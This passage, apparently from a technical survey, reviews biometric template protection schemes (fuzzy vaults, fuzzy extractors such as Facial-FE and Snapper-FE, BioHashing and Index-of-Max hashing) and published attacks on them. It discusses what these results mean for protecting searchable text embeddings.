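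Adding a layer of protection to a fuzzy vault helps only if an attacker can't break the layers one at a time. One design hid the y value of each stored point behind a description of the ridges around that minutia. The false accept rate fell from 0.7% to 0.01%, but this overstates the security gain. The layer's error-correcting code was so sparse that a wrong description almost never decoded to anything. An attacker could therefore recognize a correct description by its successful decoding. With a collection of descriptions, the attacker could remove the layer point by point and then attack the plain vault underneath. Denser codes did improve the brute-force security.

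Tams and colleagues recommended using at least five fingers. Here too, a second finger in the vault multiplies the attacker's work only if the attacker can't test a guess for one finger without the other. *Multi-Biometric Fuzzy Vault* (2023) lists a vault over four fingerprints with 60 bits of false-accept security that still accepted 95% of genuine attempts. By comparison, the single-finger vault with k = 9 has a false accept rate of 1 in 180, which is between 7 and 8 bits, counting each attempted login as one guess.

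### Two vaults from one finger

Using more fingers doesn't protect a person who has enrolled in two systems. Tams recounts that Scheirer and Boult first drew attention to this danger in 2007. The two vaults contain different random chaff, but their genuine points lie in nearly the same places because they come from the same finger. An attacker can lay one vault over the other, shift and rotate it until as many points as possible coincide, and keep only those points. This removes most of the chaff, and the attacker can then recover the secret polynomial by interpolation.

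Kholmatov and Yanıkoğlu (2008) tested this in *Realization of correlation attack against fuzzy vault scheme*, using 400 vaults made from 200 pairs of matching fingerprints. They unlocked 59% of the pairs. For 41% of all vaults, they could also link an unknown vault to a short list containing its partner, which breaks unlinkability even when the fingerprint stays hidden. According to Tams, the attack took 50 seconds on average, while brute force on one such vault would take a single core about three days.

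An attacker can also identify chaff points when one set of features locks several vaults. *A collusion attack on the fuzzy vault scheme* describes how to find and remove them, and the work speeds up as the vault shrinks. The attack requires that the vaults leave some possible positions unused.

The countermeasure is to fill every possible position. Mihăilescu suggested a regular grid in 2007, and Tams built and tested one. The system rounds each minutia to the nearest point of a hexagonal grid with a spacing of 29 pixels, and rounds its angle to one of six values. This gives 242 × 6 = 1,452 possible features. Those found in the finger become genuine points and the rest become chaff. Every vault then contains the same 1,452 x values, so an attacker learns nothing by laying one vault over another.

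The grid did not reduce accuracy. At k = 10, the new vault accepted 72.6% of genuine attempts, compared with 67.5% for the old one, and made no false accepts. Counting only the first two scans of each finger, as much of the literature does, raises its acceptance rate to 91%. Brute force would take about 192 years on four cores, but the false-accept attack would take about five hours. A single finger therefore still gives weak protection, although the grid solved the problem of linked vaults.

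These results still used the originals to line up the scans. Tams and colleagues later added an automatic method for finding a reference point in each print. At k = 10, the complete system accepted 79% of genuine attempts, measured on the first two scans, with a false-accept security of 2³¹. The security figure is measured in decoding attempts, so we can't compare it directly with 1/FAR for a whole login.

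They also replaced the list of points with a single polynomial:

V(x) = f(x) + (x − a₁)(x − a₂) … (x − aₜ)

Here a₁ to aₜ are the features of the finger. At each of them the product is zero, so V equals f, and everywhere else V differs from f. The chaff is now implicit, and a record takes only 108 bytes. But this compact form is vulnerable again when an attacker has several records of the same finger. Merkle and Tams (2013) had studied attacks that compare two such polynomials algebraically, without overlaying points. In the experiments of Tams and colleagues at k = 10, one such attack linked 35% of related pairs and fully recovered the features in 30%. It never linked unrelated records.

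To prevent this, they shuffled the numbering of the features differently for each record. The shuffle is public, much like the salt that a system adds to a password before hashing it. After shuffling, the attack linked no records. They had no proof that the public shuffles were safe against other attacks, and called for further research. Geißner and Rathgeb (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap in Biometric Cryptosystems*, still shuffle the numbering separately for each record.

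### What carries over to text

Geißner and Rathgeb build vaults from neural network embeddings of faces, fingerprints and irises instead of from minutiae. In the simplest version, the set consists of the positions of the positive numbers in a 512-number embedding, about 256 of them. With k = 96 and 256 positions, the vault opens when at least 156 positions agree. Two unrelated embeddings would share about 128 by chance. Because vaults can be built from embeddings, the attacks on vaults are also relevant to text embeddings.

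First, if an attacker can test guesses against a stored value, that value is no safer than the right guess is hard to find. The polynomial reconstruction problem remains hard, but false-accept attacks don't require solving it. They require only a list of plausible fingers and a way to tell when one fits. With text, the list is a reference corpus. If the stolen record comes from a set of a million candidate texts, an attacker who can test them needs at most a million attempts, which is 20 bits of security whatever the protection. Juels and Sudan noted a similar limit for someone who publishes a vault to find a like-minded person among six billion people. That person can't expect even 33 bits of security, because a well-informed attacker can guess who the like-minded person is. They proposed keeping such vaults online, where the owner can limit the number of attempts, but that doesn't help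 once someone has stolen the store.

Encryption does not solve the problem if an attacker can still submit guesses and learn whether they match. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) examines what an attacker can learn from these answers. Its results apply to any protection that preserves recognition accuracy, including homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read.

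Second, an attacker may be able to recover from two protected copies what a single copy hides. This problem is worse for text in one respect, because two embeddings of the same document are almost identical before protection, whereas two scans of a finger differ and the correlation attack has to cope with the difference. A test on a single protected copy therefore can't show that a defence is safe for a document stored twice, as the re-keyed records in SHARD illustrate.

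The analogy is limited because search requires ranking, which a fuzzy vault does not support. Shuffling each record separately would also add as much work to a search as giving each record its own key.

Ranking also helps the attacker. Someone who tries an almost matching fingerprint on a vault learns nothing from the failure, but embeddings that support ranking give better guesses higher scores, and vec2text uses this feedback. For text, the false accept rate may therefore overstate the work an attacker has to do.

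The available remedies differ too. Adding a second finger can strengthen a fingerprint vault, but a short note has nothing equivalent to add. Tams was reluctant to add a password to the vault because people forget passwords or choose weak ones, problems that biometrics were supposed to solve. A company that searches its own documents can avoid these problems by having its software hold a long random key. An attacker who has the store but not the key can't run the simple test that broke the fingerprint vaults.

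## Fuzzy extractors for Euclidean embeddings

A fuzzy vault protects a set of points, but face and text encoders produce a long list of numbers, and a new photo or an edited sentence changes every number slightly. Cryptographers handle this noise with a fuzzy extractor, which turns an embedding into a random-looking key and returns exactly the same key from any later embedding close enough to the first. The system stores a hash of the key, along with the public helper data needed to reproduce the key from a later embedding.

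### Correcting a reading without storing it

The idea goes back to *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (Juels and Wattenberg, 1999), which uses an error-correcting code. This is a set of strings, called codewords, that are far enough apart that a codeword with a few wrong digits is still closest to the right one. Normally a sender turns a message into a codeword before transmitting it. A fingerprint can't be turned into a codeword before it is scanned, so Juels and Wattenberg treated the fingerprint template as if it were already a damaged codeword.

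Let w be the template, written as a string of n bits. At enrolment, the system picks a random codeword c and stores the offset s = w − c and a hash of c. (For bits, adding and subtracting both mean flipping each bit of one string where the other has a 1.) When a new reading w′ arrives, the system computes w′ − s, which equals c plus the errors in the new reading. If there are few enough errors, the decoder removes them to recover c, and the hash matches.

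The smallest example uses a code with two codewords, 000 and 111, which corrects one wrong bit by majority vote. If the template is 101 and the random codeword is 111, the offset is 010. A new reading of 100 has one wrong bit. Combining it with the offset gives 110, the majority vote turns that into 111, and combining 111 with the offset gives back the template, 101. A thief who has the offset can narrow the template from eight possibilities to two, 101 and 010, so the offset reveals two of the three bits of information.

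Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, separated the scheme into two parts. The first is a secure sketch, which is helper data that lets the system recover w exactly from any reading within distance t, while w stays hard to guess for anyone who has only the sketch. Using the offset as the secure sketch is called the code-offset construction. The second part hashes the recovered w down to a shorter key R, using a randomly chosen hash function stored with the sketch. Juels and Wattenberg had used the codeword itself as the secret, which is safe only if all templates are equally likely. Otherwise, the offset makes some codewords more likely than others.

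A fuzzy extractor is secure if someone who sees the helper data can hardly tell R from a uniformly random string. The permitted difference is ε, and Dodis and colleagues suggest 2⁻⁸⁰ for practical use.

A key can meet this definition and still reveal a lot about the reading. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena give an example in which the possible readings are 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13, and the key is the reading divided by 4 and rounded down. All four keys are equally likely and the helper data is constant, so the scheme is perfectly secure by the definition. But a thief who finds the key 2 knows the reading was 8 or 9. The system must therefore store only a one-way hash of the key. Prabhakar and colleagues also ask for a stronger property, that a thief with everything in the store can't find any embedding within distance t of the original.

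### What the helper data costs

Min-entropy measures how hard a template is to guess in a single attempt. If the most likely template has a probability of 1 in 1,024, the min-entropy is 10 bits. Helper data can help the attacker a lot or not at all, so Dodis and colleagues average the attacker's chance of success before converting it to bits. Suppose helper data reveals a 1,000-bit secret completely half the time and reveals nothing otherwise. Averaging the bits would give 500, although the attacker guesses right more than half the time. Averaging the chances first gives slightly less than 1 bit.

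For a code with 2ᵏ codewords of n bits each, the offset costs at most n − k bits. The system publishes n bits, and k of them come from its own random choice of codeword. Extracting the key costs a further 2 log₂(1/ε) − 2 bits. A template with min-entropy m therefore yields a key of length

ℓ = m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

One standard code has n = 1,023 and k = 573 and corrects up to 50 wrong bits, about 5% of the template. Its helper data shortens the key that can be extracted by 450 bits, and the extraction step, with ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, shortens it by another 158.

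| Min-entropy of the template (bits) | Left after the helper data | Guaranteed key length |
|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 573 | 415 |
| 700 | 250 | 92 |
| 600 | 150 | none |
| 400 | none | none |

A template with 600 bits of min-entropy is infeasible to guess, but the formula doesn't guarantee a key from it. Relaxing ε to 2⁻⁴⁰ would allow a 72-bit key. At 400 bits, no choice of ε helps, because the helper data may reveal the entire template.

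A better code would reduce the loss, but Dodis and colleagues proved a limit on how much. The templates that could have produced a given value of the helper data must form an error-correcting code, because if a reading lay within distance t of two of them, the system couldn't tell which was right. There can't be more of these templates than the largest possible code has codewords. For 1,023 bits and 50 errors, counting the strings within 50 errors of each codeword shows that any secure sketch loses at least about 284 bits of a uniformly random template. The limit for fuzzy extractors differs by less than one bit. With the best possible code, the code-offset construction reaches the limit for uniformly random templates. Dodis and colleagues conjectured that the construction is also the best possible for other templates but couldn't prove it.

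### More errors than entropy

Real biometrics often fall in the bottom row of the table. Fuller, Reyzin and Smith (2020), in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, use the iris as an example. A scan is 2,048 bits long but has only an estimated 249 bits of entropy, and the system has to tolerate more than 205 wrong bits. About 2¹⁰²⁴ error patterns have that many wrong bits or fewer, so the worst-case count leaves 249 − 1,024 = −775 bits. Canetti, Fuller and colleagues (2014), in *Key Derivation From Noisy Sources With More Errors Than Entropy*, found the same for other sources that matter in practice, and most known constructions can't be used for them.

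A negative result means that the proof guarantees nothing. It doesn't mean that an attacker can guess an iris. The closest two different irises that Fuller and colleagues cite were 548 bits apart, well beyond the tolerance. They therefore proposed a more exact measure, fuzzy min-entropy, which uses the chance that the attacker's best single guess lands within distance t of the template W:

H = −log₂ (max over w′ of Pr[W is within t of w′])

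No fuzzy extractor can produce a key longer than the fuzzy min-entropy, because any guess within distance t of the original reading reproduces the key by design. Fuzzy min-entropy is closely related to the false-accept attack on fingerprint vaults. The best guess is at least as likely to be accepted as a random stranger's reading, so if the system accepts every reading within t, fuzzy min-entropy is at most log₂(1/FAR), where FAR is the false-accept rate.

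Fuller and colleagues then showed that enough fuzzy min-entropy guarantees that a fuzzy extractor exists if the designer knows the exact probability of every possible reading. The key can then be almost as long as the fuzzy min-entropy allows, although computing it may take impractically long. But nobody knows the exact distribution of faces or irises, so a design has to work for a whole family of distributions. Fuller and colleagues constructed families in which every distribution has plenty of fuzzy min-entropy, yet no single fuzzy extractor is secure for most distributions in the family. The system sees only one reading at enrolment, while the attacker may know much more about the distribution it came from, for example from data collected years later. Fuller and Peng extended these negative results to Euclidean distance.

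The impossibility proofs assume attackers with unlimited computing power. Against realistic attackers, a single construction could in principle work for every distribution with enough fuzzy min-entropy, but the known one needs heavy cryptographic tools whose security is disputed. Fuller's *Impossibility of Efficient Information-Theoretic Fuzzy Extraction* also describes a wide gap between what is possible against these two kinds of attacker.

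### The leak in Euclidean schemes

Face recognition usually compares embeddings by Euclidean distance. For embeddings of length 1, |x − y|² = 2(1 − cos(x, y)), so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank matches in the same order. A fuzzy extractor for these embeddings should correct every error up to some distance, which would mean dividing the space into balls. Balls leave gaps between them, as *A Linear-Time Algorithm for the Closest Vector Problem of Triangular Lattices* (2024) points out, so designers approximate them with the cells of a lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and each point's cell is the region closer to it than to any other lattice point. The lattice points serve as codewords.

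Facial-FE, which Zhang, Cui and Yu published in 2021, finds the lattice point c nearest to the embedding x and stores the offset c − x as helper data, next to a hash. This offset can reveal much of the embedding. In the simplest lattice, the whole numbers, the nearest point to an embedding of (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 1.2) is (0, 0, 0, 1), so the offset is (−0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2). Reversing the signs gives the first three numbers of the embedding exactly and gets only the fourth wrong.

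Two photos of the same face must fall into the same cell, so Facial-FE must shrink the embedding until it is small compared with the cells. Most of its coordinates are then close to zero. When Prabhakar and colleagues tuned the scheme to accept a usable share of genuine users, the nearest lattice points typically had more than 194 zeros among their 512 coordinates. A larger scale would leak less, but it would put photos of the same person in different cells, so the system would reject most genuine users.

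Choosing the lattice point at random, as the code-offset construction prescribes, doesn't solve this, because an attacker can round the offset to the nearest lattice point and subtract to get the same remainder. The offset therefore always reveals the embedding's position within its cell. If most embeddings fall in a few cells, that position contains nearly all the information in the embedding.

The helper data also narrows down the possible keys. Prabhakar and colleagues ran a large collection of faces through the helper data and counted the resulting keys. Several photos of the right person should mostly give the same key, so an attacker can discard anyone whose photos mostly give different keys. This reduced the remaining entropy.

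Their attack, called PIPE, assumes a thief who has everything the system stores, a public collection of faces, and the ability to query the face encoder. It first uses the stored data to get a substitute for the embedding, which for Facial-FE is the offset. It then trains an image generator to draw a face from such substitutes. Prabhakar and colleagues trained the generator on 9,177 people from the CelebA collection and tested it on people it had not seen, including some from two other collections. An attack counted as successful if the encoder placed the generated face within the normal acceptance distance of the original.

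PIPE succeeded in 61.4% to 99.8% of cases against schemes of this type, including a randomised variant, while one earlier attack succeeded in as few as 0.8%, about the same as guessing. In an earlier version of the paper, a random stranger's face fell within the acceptance distance about 1% of the time with the FaceNet encoder. PIPE came close to 100% against the version of Facial-FE that uses E8, an eight-dimensional lattice. Its success against the versions built on the 24-dimensional Leech lattice was still rising when training ended, so the lower figures may understate the leak. The earlier attacks were designed for ordinary embeddings and some failed on the altered data, which could have made a leaking defence look secure.

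### Snapper-FE

Prabhakar and colleagues' first defence, L2FE-Hash, added the embedding to a random point of a random lattice. It stored the sum, the lattice and a hash of the secret that selected the point. It resisted PIPE, but with FaceNet embeddings it accepted only 65% of genuine attempts and wrongly accepted 4% of strangers. The current version of the paper, from December 2026, reports that two enrolments of the same face break a scheme of the same design, which it calls Randomized FE. Dodis and colleagues' definitions expressly exclude attackers who see helper data from several related readings.

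The replacement, Snapper-FE, stores no offset. It divides the embedding into 21 blocks and rounds each one to its nearest lattice point. It hashes each rounded block with a fresh random key and stores only the keys and the hashes. At login it rounds the new embedding in the same way, hashes the blocks with the stored keys, and accepts the user if at least 4 of the 21 hashes match.

Without an offset, the system can't move a reading back to the middle of its cell, so a small change often pushes a block across a boundary. The low threshold makes up for this. If each block independently had a 30% chance of staying the same from one photo to the next, all 21 would almost never match, but at least four would match 91% of the time.

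In a test on 1,000 people from CelebA, Snapper-FE with a single photo accepted 85.1% of genuine attempts and 4.6% of strangers. A majority vote over 25 photos improved these rates to 93.4% and 1.3%. The scheme runs in about 0.9 milliseconds. PIPE's success against it stayed near random guessing, even with longer training.

Prabhakar and colleagues also prove a limit on any attacker's chance of finding an embedding within distance t of the original. The proof treats the hash as an ideal random function, and the limit is a sum of three terms:

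2⁻ᴴ + Q · 2⁻ʰ + N²/K

The first term, in which H is the fuzzy min-entropy of the embeddings, covers an attacker who guesses without looking at the store, and no scheme can avoid it. The second covers an attacker who guesses a rounded block and checks it against the stored hash. Q is the number of such checks, and each block must have at least h bits of min-entropy even for someone who knows the blocks before it. The third term covers the chance that two of the N = 21 blocks receive the same key, which is negligible when the number K of possible keys is large.

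The guarantee is weak when h is small, and Prabhakar and colleagues did not measure h for real faces. Their error rates show that it must be small. If 4.6% of pairs of strangers match on at least 4 blocks, two strangers share at least 0.18 blocks on average, so at least one of the 21 blocks must match between strangers 0.9% of the time or more. That block has a min-entropy below 7 bits, so the second term passes 1 after little more than 100 checks, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

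The first term has the same problem, and it comes from the faces themselves. In the earlier version's test, unprotected FaceNet embeddings had a false accept rate of 0.8%, which limits the fuzzy min-entropy to about 7 bits. The experiments' success rates are based on one reconstruction per stolen record, but a thief can test as many faces as they like. At a false accept rate of 4.6%, about 15 strangers' photos give an even chance of opening the record. Snapper-FE does stop the thief from reading a face directly out of the helper data, which was possible with Facial-FE.

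### What a match could do for text

Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the scheme and its theory would also work for other noisy data, such as text and audio, but their experiments cover only faces. The definitions do carry over, since they refer only to vectors and distances. Whether the scheme would be useful depends on what an operator wants to do with the stored texts, because it can only check whether two embeddings match.

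A yes-or-no answer is enough to find near-duplicates. A company could check whether a newly received document is a lightly edited copy of one in its archive, or whether a leaked memo resembles one of its own. A hash of the text would be enough to find exact copies, so the fuzzy scheme would be useful only for edited ones. It is not yet known how many blocks survive a typical edit, and the number would differ between encoders.

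For each check, the system would round the query's embedding once but repeat the hashing for every record, because each record has its own keys. With 21 blocks, a million documents would need 21 million hashes per query, which takes an ordinary processor seconds. That is acceptable for an occasional duplicate check but slow for a search box.

The scheme can't rank documents. In the earlier example of the doctor searching four notes for "trouble breathing at night", the relevant asthma note had a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the query, and the irrelevant note about a new baby had 0.80. The corresponding Euclidean distances are 0.89 and 0.63. A scheme that tolerates a distance of 0.89 accepts both notes and returns them in no particular order, and one that tolerates less misses the asthma note.

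The number of matching blocks is too crude a measure of closeness to help search much. Snapper-FE had to set its threshold at 4 matching blocks out of 21 to recognise the same face in two photos. Most relevant documents are only moderately close to the query, and many would probably share no blocks with it.

Raising the tolerance t to match such documents would also make the store easier to attack, because a wider tolerance accepts more guesses and so lowers the fuzzy min-entropy. If the tolerance were wide enough for a short question to match a passage that answers it, an attacker could succeed with any text on roughly the right subject.

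Even a narrow tolerance leaves text exposed to anyone who steals the store and has a reference corpus. Snapper-FE has no secret key, since the keys for its hashes are stored with the hashes. A thief can therefore run the same duplicate check as the owner, computing the same 21 hashes per candidate text.

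## Cancelable biometric transforms

Cancelable biometrics, which Ratha, Connell and Bolle proposed in 2001, gives a score, whereas a fuzzy extractor gives only a yes or no and so can't rank documents. At enrolment, the system transforms the template with a function that depends on a key, and stores only the result. At login, it transforms the new reading with the same key and measures how far apart the two results are. The function should keep similar templates similar but make the original infeasible to recover. After a theft, the operator issues a new key and computes a new protected template from the same finger or face.

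This biometric scheme comes closest to what a search system needs, because a score can rank documents as well as accept or reject a person. The comparison itself doesn't require the key, so a company could transform its documents and queries and let an outside host rank the results.

### BioHashing and Index-of-Max hashing

In BioHashing, which Teoh and colleagues introduced in 2004, the key seeds a random number generator that produces a set of directions at right angles to one another. The system multiplies the embedding x by each direction r, adds up the products as in cosine similarity, and keeps one bit:

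bᵢ = 1 if rᵢ · x ≥ τ, otherwise 0

Here τ is a fixed threshold. For example, with τ = 0 and the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the embedding (0.6, 0.8) gives dot products of 0.96 and 0.28. Both exceed τ, so the system stores the bits 11. A new reading from the same person, (0.7, 0.7), also gives 11, while a stranger's embedding, (0.9, −0.4), gives 10.

Each bit records which side of a random plane the embedding is on, and such a plane seldom separates two embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. With a threshold of 0, the chance that a plane separates them is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two embeddings 36 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.81) differ in about a fifth of their bits, and two at right angles differ in about half. The share of matching bits therefore estimates the original similarity.

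Jin, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics*, criticised BioHashing because its accuracy depends on keeping the key secret, and because someone who knows the projection directions and the projected values can partly recover the original embedding. They proposed Index-of-Max hashing, in which the system uses the key to generate m groups of k random vectors. For each group, it takes the dot product of the embedding with every vector and stores only the index of the vector with the largest result. With the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a group containing (0.5, −1), (1.2, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.9), the results are −0.5, 0.96 and 0.48, so the system stores a 2. It accepts a login if a large enough share of the m indices match.

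A second version uses shuffles instead of random vectors. It shuffles the embedding's numbers in two ways, multiplies the two shuffled lists position by position, and stores the position of the largest of the first k products. Both versions record an order and discard the actual values. Jin and colleagues expected this to hide the embedding well.

### Solving for an embedding that matches

Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues (2019), in *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing*, attacked both versions on the designers' fingerprint data, with five scans from each of 100 people. They assumed that the thief has the protected template and its key.

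A thief can learn a lot from the order alone. In the example, the stored 2 means that the second vector gave the largest result, so if the unknown embedding is (a, b), then 0.7a + 1.3b ≥ 0 and 1.6a ≥ 0.6b. The recommended setting of the first version stores 300 indices with 16 vectors per group, which gives 4,500 such inequalities for the 299 unknown numbers of a fingerprint embedding. Finding a solution is a routine optimisation problem that took seconds on a desktop computer. Any solution reproduces the stored template exactly, so the system always accepts it. The shuffled version multiplies unknowns together, but the same approach works after taking logarithms, which turns the products into sums.

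| Property | Designers' analysis | With the key and template stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an embedding the system accepts | 2⁴² operations (random vectors), 2²⁵² (shuffles) | Seconds for both, with certain acceptance |
| Renewability | Satisfied | Old solution passes under a new key for all 100 users (random vectors), and for the average user (shuffles) |
| Unlinkability | Satisfied | 97% of decisions correct (random vectors), 83% (shuffles); guessing gives 50% |
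| Recovering the exact original | 2³⁵⁸⁸ operations for both | 2³⁴³³ (random vectors), no improvement (shuffles) |

To test renewability, Atighehchi and colleagues computed a solution from a stolen record and used it against a template made from another scan with a new key, which the thief also knew. For the version with random vectors, 44.6% of the indices matched on average, and the lowest match was 17.7%. The designers' thresholds of 1% and 6% were lenient, since two embeddings at right angles would agree on 6.25% of indices (one in 16) by chance, but even the lowest match was nearly three times that. The shuffled version held up slightly better. Its average match was 25.2%, but the lowest was 3%, below its threshold of 11%, so at least one user was safe. With two stolen records per user, the lowest match rose to 12.8%, which put every user above the threshold.

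Jin and colleagues tested unlinkability by comparing protected templates with each other. The scores for the same finger under different keys overlapped heavily with the scores for different fingers. Atighehchi and colleagues instead estimated the original behind each template and compared the estimates. For the version with random vectors, they judged two templates to be from the same finger if at least 170 of the 299 numbers in their estimates had the same sign. This was correct for 95% of same-finger pairs and 99% of different-finger pairs. An unlinkability test that compares only protected templates can therefore miss links that appear once an attacker partly undoes the protection.

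The huge figures for exact recovery, which count the ways to fill in 299 numbers with 4,636 possible values each, offer little reassurance. An attacker doesn't need an exact copy, since two scans of the same finger never agree exactly either. Atighehchi and colleagues therefore measured how often their attack got within 0.33 of the original, a distance at which unprotected matching would accept 3% of strangers. For the version with random vectors, an arbitrary solution was that close in only 2% of cases. The solution nearest to the average fingerprint was close enough in 77%, and the solution nearest to a fingerprint of the attacker's own in 98%. At a stricter distance of 0.2, the best rate fell to 27%, and at 0.1 it was zero.

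Atighehchi and colleagues tested only attacks that require the key, so their results don't show how much a stolen template reveals without it.

### Similarity as a guide

Dong, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Security Risk of Cancelable Biometrics*, used a more general attack that needs no inequalities. The thief again has the key and a protected template. A genetic algorithm starts from 200 random embeddings, transforms each with the key and compares the results with the stolen template. It keeps the embeddings whose results match best, mixes them, makes small random changes and repeats.

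The attack works because the transform preserves similarity. An embedding closer to the original usually has a protected form closer to the stored one, so the attacker can use the score to judge whether a change helped. The matcher relies on the same property to recognise a noisy new reading, and vec2text uses it to improve its guesses.

Dong and colleagues tested an attack using face embeddings of 158 people. The attack succeeded if a second system, which had enrolled the same person with a different key, accepted the embedding it found. The attacker knew both keys. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time against 500-bit BioHashing, taking 17 seconds per template, and 41.0% of the time against Index-of-Max hashing with 500 indices, taking 14 seconds. Each system accepted 5% to 6% of ordinary strangers.

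The number of stored bits made a large difference to BioHashing. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common.

| Bits | Equal error rate | Strangers accepted | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.95% | 24.12% | 28.28% |
| 64 | 7.80% | 7.11% | 11.35% |
| 200 | 5.49% | 5.43% | 28.78% |
| 300 | 5.34% | 5.18% | 51.62% |
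| 500 | 5.29% | 5.22% | 85.54% |

Lengthening the code from 200 to 500 bits improved the equal error rate by only 0.2 percentage points but tripled the attack's success. Dong and colleagues recommend codes of intermediate length, because short codes accept too many strangers even without an attack.

They also offer a proof that an embedding which matches closely under one key will match under another, as long as the projections don't stretch distances. The proof treats the second projection as a further transformation of the first one's output, which is possible only if the first projection keeps all the information the second one uses. This is nearly true with 500 directions for a face embedding of 512 numbers, but not with 64 directions, which fits the low success rate in the table.

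Deliberately distorting the distances helps up to a point. Dong and colleagues tested another scheme, spectral hashing, with an adjustable distortion. A moderate setting cut the attack's success from 69% to 33% and raised the equal error rate from 5.4% to 6.4%. The strongest setting cut the attack's success to 28%, but the system then accepted 24.5% of strangers.

Switching to a different transform after a theft doesn't reliably help either. Embeddings computed from stolen BioHashing templates passed an Index-of-Max system 44% of the time, because both systems used the same face encoder. Against an improved iris scheme based on Bloom filters, a kind of compact lookup table, the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time when the second system used new keys, less often than the system accepted strangers (12.8%). When the second system kept the old keys, the attack succeeded 51.7% of the time.

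Dong and colleagues argue that some leakage is unavoidable. A transform reveals nothing about the distances between original templates only if the distances between protected templates are independent of them, and then it can't be used for matching. The argument is correct, but it doesn't show how large the leak must be. Their measure of leakage is a poor guide to the risk of attack, since it stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 bits in the distortion experiment while the attack's success fell by more than half.

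### The Cancelable Biometrics Vault

In 2020, Ouda, Nandakumar and Ross proposed a vault that uses cancelable templates to lock a secret, such as a disk encryption key. For each 1 in the secret, the vault stores a protected form of the user's template, and for each 0 a protected form of a random fake. Every record uses fresh randomness. A new reading from the user matches only the real records, which recovers the secret, and a stored hash confirms it. The design fails if anyone can sort the records into two groups without a reading.

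Lacharme and Thiry-Atighehchi (2025) showed how to recover the secret from the stored records in *Cryptanalysis of Cancelable Biometrics Vault*. The transform combines the template with a random string and stores the result. It also cuts the random string into short words and stores each word's parity, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. Together, these values reveal the parity of each corresponding word of the template. Records of the same template always have the same parities, so an attacker can use them to sort the records. If the first words of the real and fake templates have the same parity, the attacker moves on to the next word. Because the words come in two lengths, the attacker is left with four candidate secrets and checks them against the hash.

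The vault is still insecure when every 0 gets a different fake. At each word, about half of the remaining fakes disagree with the majority and can be identified. Lacharme and Thiry-Atighehchi recovered a 128-bit secret in less than a second from both versions, using random data in place of real iris scans. The real records are easy to separate from the fakes because they all come from one enrolment reading and have no noise between them. Repeated embeddings of one document have the same weakness.

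The attack doesn't reveal the template itself. For a toy template of 8 bits split into two words, 64 templates produce the same record. The attacker can list all 64 but can't tell which is the user's.

### The original or a preimage

A preimage is any input that produces the stored value, and the term usually also covers inputs close enough for the system to accept. Atighehchi and colleagues distinguish vectors that match after the transform from vectors that are close to the original before the transform. A thief needs only the first kind to log in as someone else, because the system accepts it as it would the owner's fingerprint.

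A thief who steals a text store wants to know what the text says, not log in with it, so the recovered vector has to be close to the original embedding. A vector that merely matches may be useless. For example, the solutions for shuffled Index-of-Max hashing contain only positive numbers, because they rely on logarithms, which are defined only for positive numbers. Real embeddings also contain negative numbers.

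For search, though, a vector that matches the protected form is likely to point in nearly the same direction as the original embedding, because the protected form must record that direction in some detail to rank documents accurately. With random-vector Index-of-Max hashing, the matching vectors found had the right sign for about 81% of the numbers. If the values are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees from the original and a cosine similarity of 0.83. The method hides the embedding's length, since doubling every number leaves the index unchanged, but this doesn't help when all embeddings have length 1.

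As with Snapper-FE, a thief with a reference corpus can skip recovery and test candidate texts against the store, though here the thief also needs the key. Mapping many vectors to one protected form then gives little protection, because probably very few of those vectors are embeddings of real texts.

### Accuracy with and without a secret key

Early BioHashing results overstated the method's accuracy because each user had a separate secret key. A stranger's template, made with a different key, then looks random regardless of the stranger's face. Dong and colleagues' 500-bit system accepts a login when about 56% of the bits agree, and a template made with the wrong key would reach that by chance about 0.4% of the time. That rate would be the same if the camera returned an identical face for every person, since all the separation comes from the key. When everyone used the same parameters,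 the system accepted 5.2% of strangers.

A fair test gives the impostor the victim's key. Jin and colleagues insisted on this stolen-key test, arguing that it is unrealistic to assume a key always stays secret. Text search with one key for the whole collection avoids the problem, because the key can't separate one document from another. The problem would return if a service gave each customer a separate key and measured recall on all their documents together. The other customers' records would then score like random vectors against the query and drop out of the ranking, inflating recall.

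### The defenders' replies

One reply to the attacks is that the key is meant to be a second factor that the user keeps outside the database. Dong and colleagues agree that their attack fails if the parameters stay secret. They also suggest that a trusted party could store the templates and return only a yes or no, or that systems could limit login attempts. As with fuzzy vaults, limiting attempts doesn't help once a thief has the record and the key.

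Atighehchi and colleagues answer that the key may be a weak password or may leak along with the template. Even keeping the key secret may not be enough. Dong and colleagues describe how Feng, Lim and Yuen estimated the unknown random directions from the stored templates of many people, then built features that matched. Such an attack needs many records made with the same directions, which a searchable text collection under a single key provides.

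If a company's software holds a long random key, the security of the store depends on whether an attacker can work out that key from known pairs. The same is true of secret rotations of text embeddings.

Another reply is to make the tests more rigorous. In addition to the ISO standards, there is a 2017 framework by Gomez-Barrero and colleagues that grades how linkable a scheme is instead of passing or failing it. Dong and colleagues point out that no similar framework exists for irreversibility. Testers who follow a standard procedure also still have to think of the attacks themselves. Index-of-Max hashing passed its designers' tests of both unlinkability and irreversibility because they hadn't tried solving the inequalities.

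Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel list 40 entries in their survey of face protection methods. Only 11 include an experimental test of irreversibility, and only 8 include one of unlinkability. The two researchers add that most of the reported findings would currently be hard to reproduce because the code and test procedures are often not public.

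## Secret rotations of text embeddings

The simplest way to protect a searchable text collection with a key is to apply the same secret rotation to every embedding. The company's software rotates each document's embedding before uploading it and each query's embedding before sending it. The host compares the rotated vectors like ordinary embeddings, so it needs no special software and returns the same results as it would without the defence.

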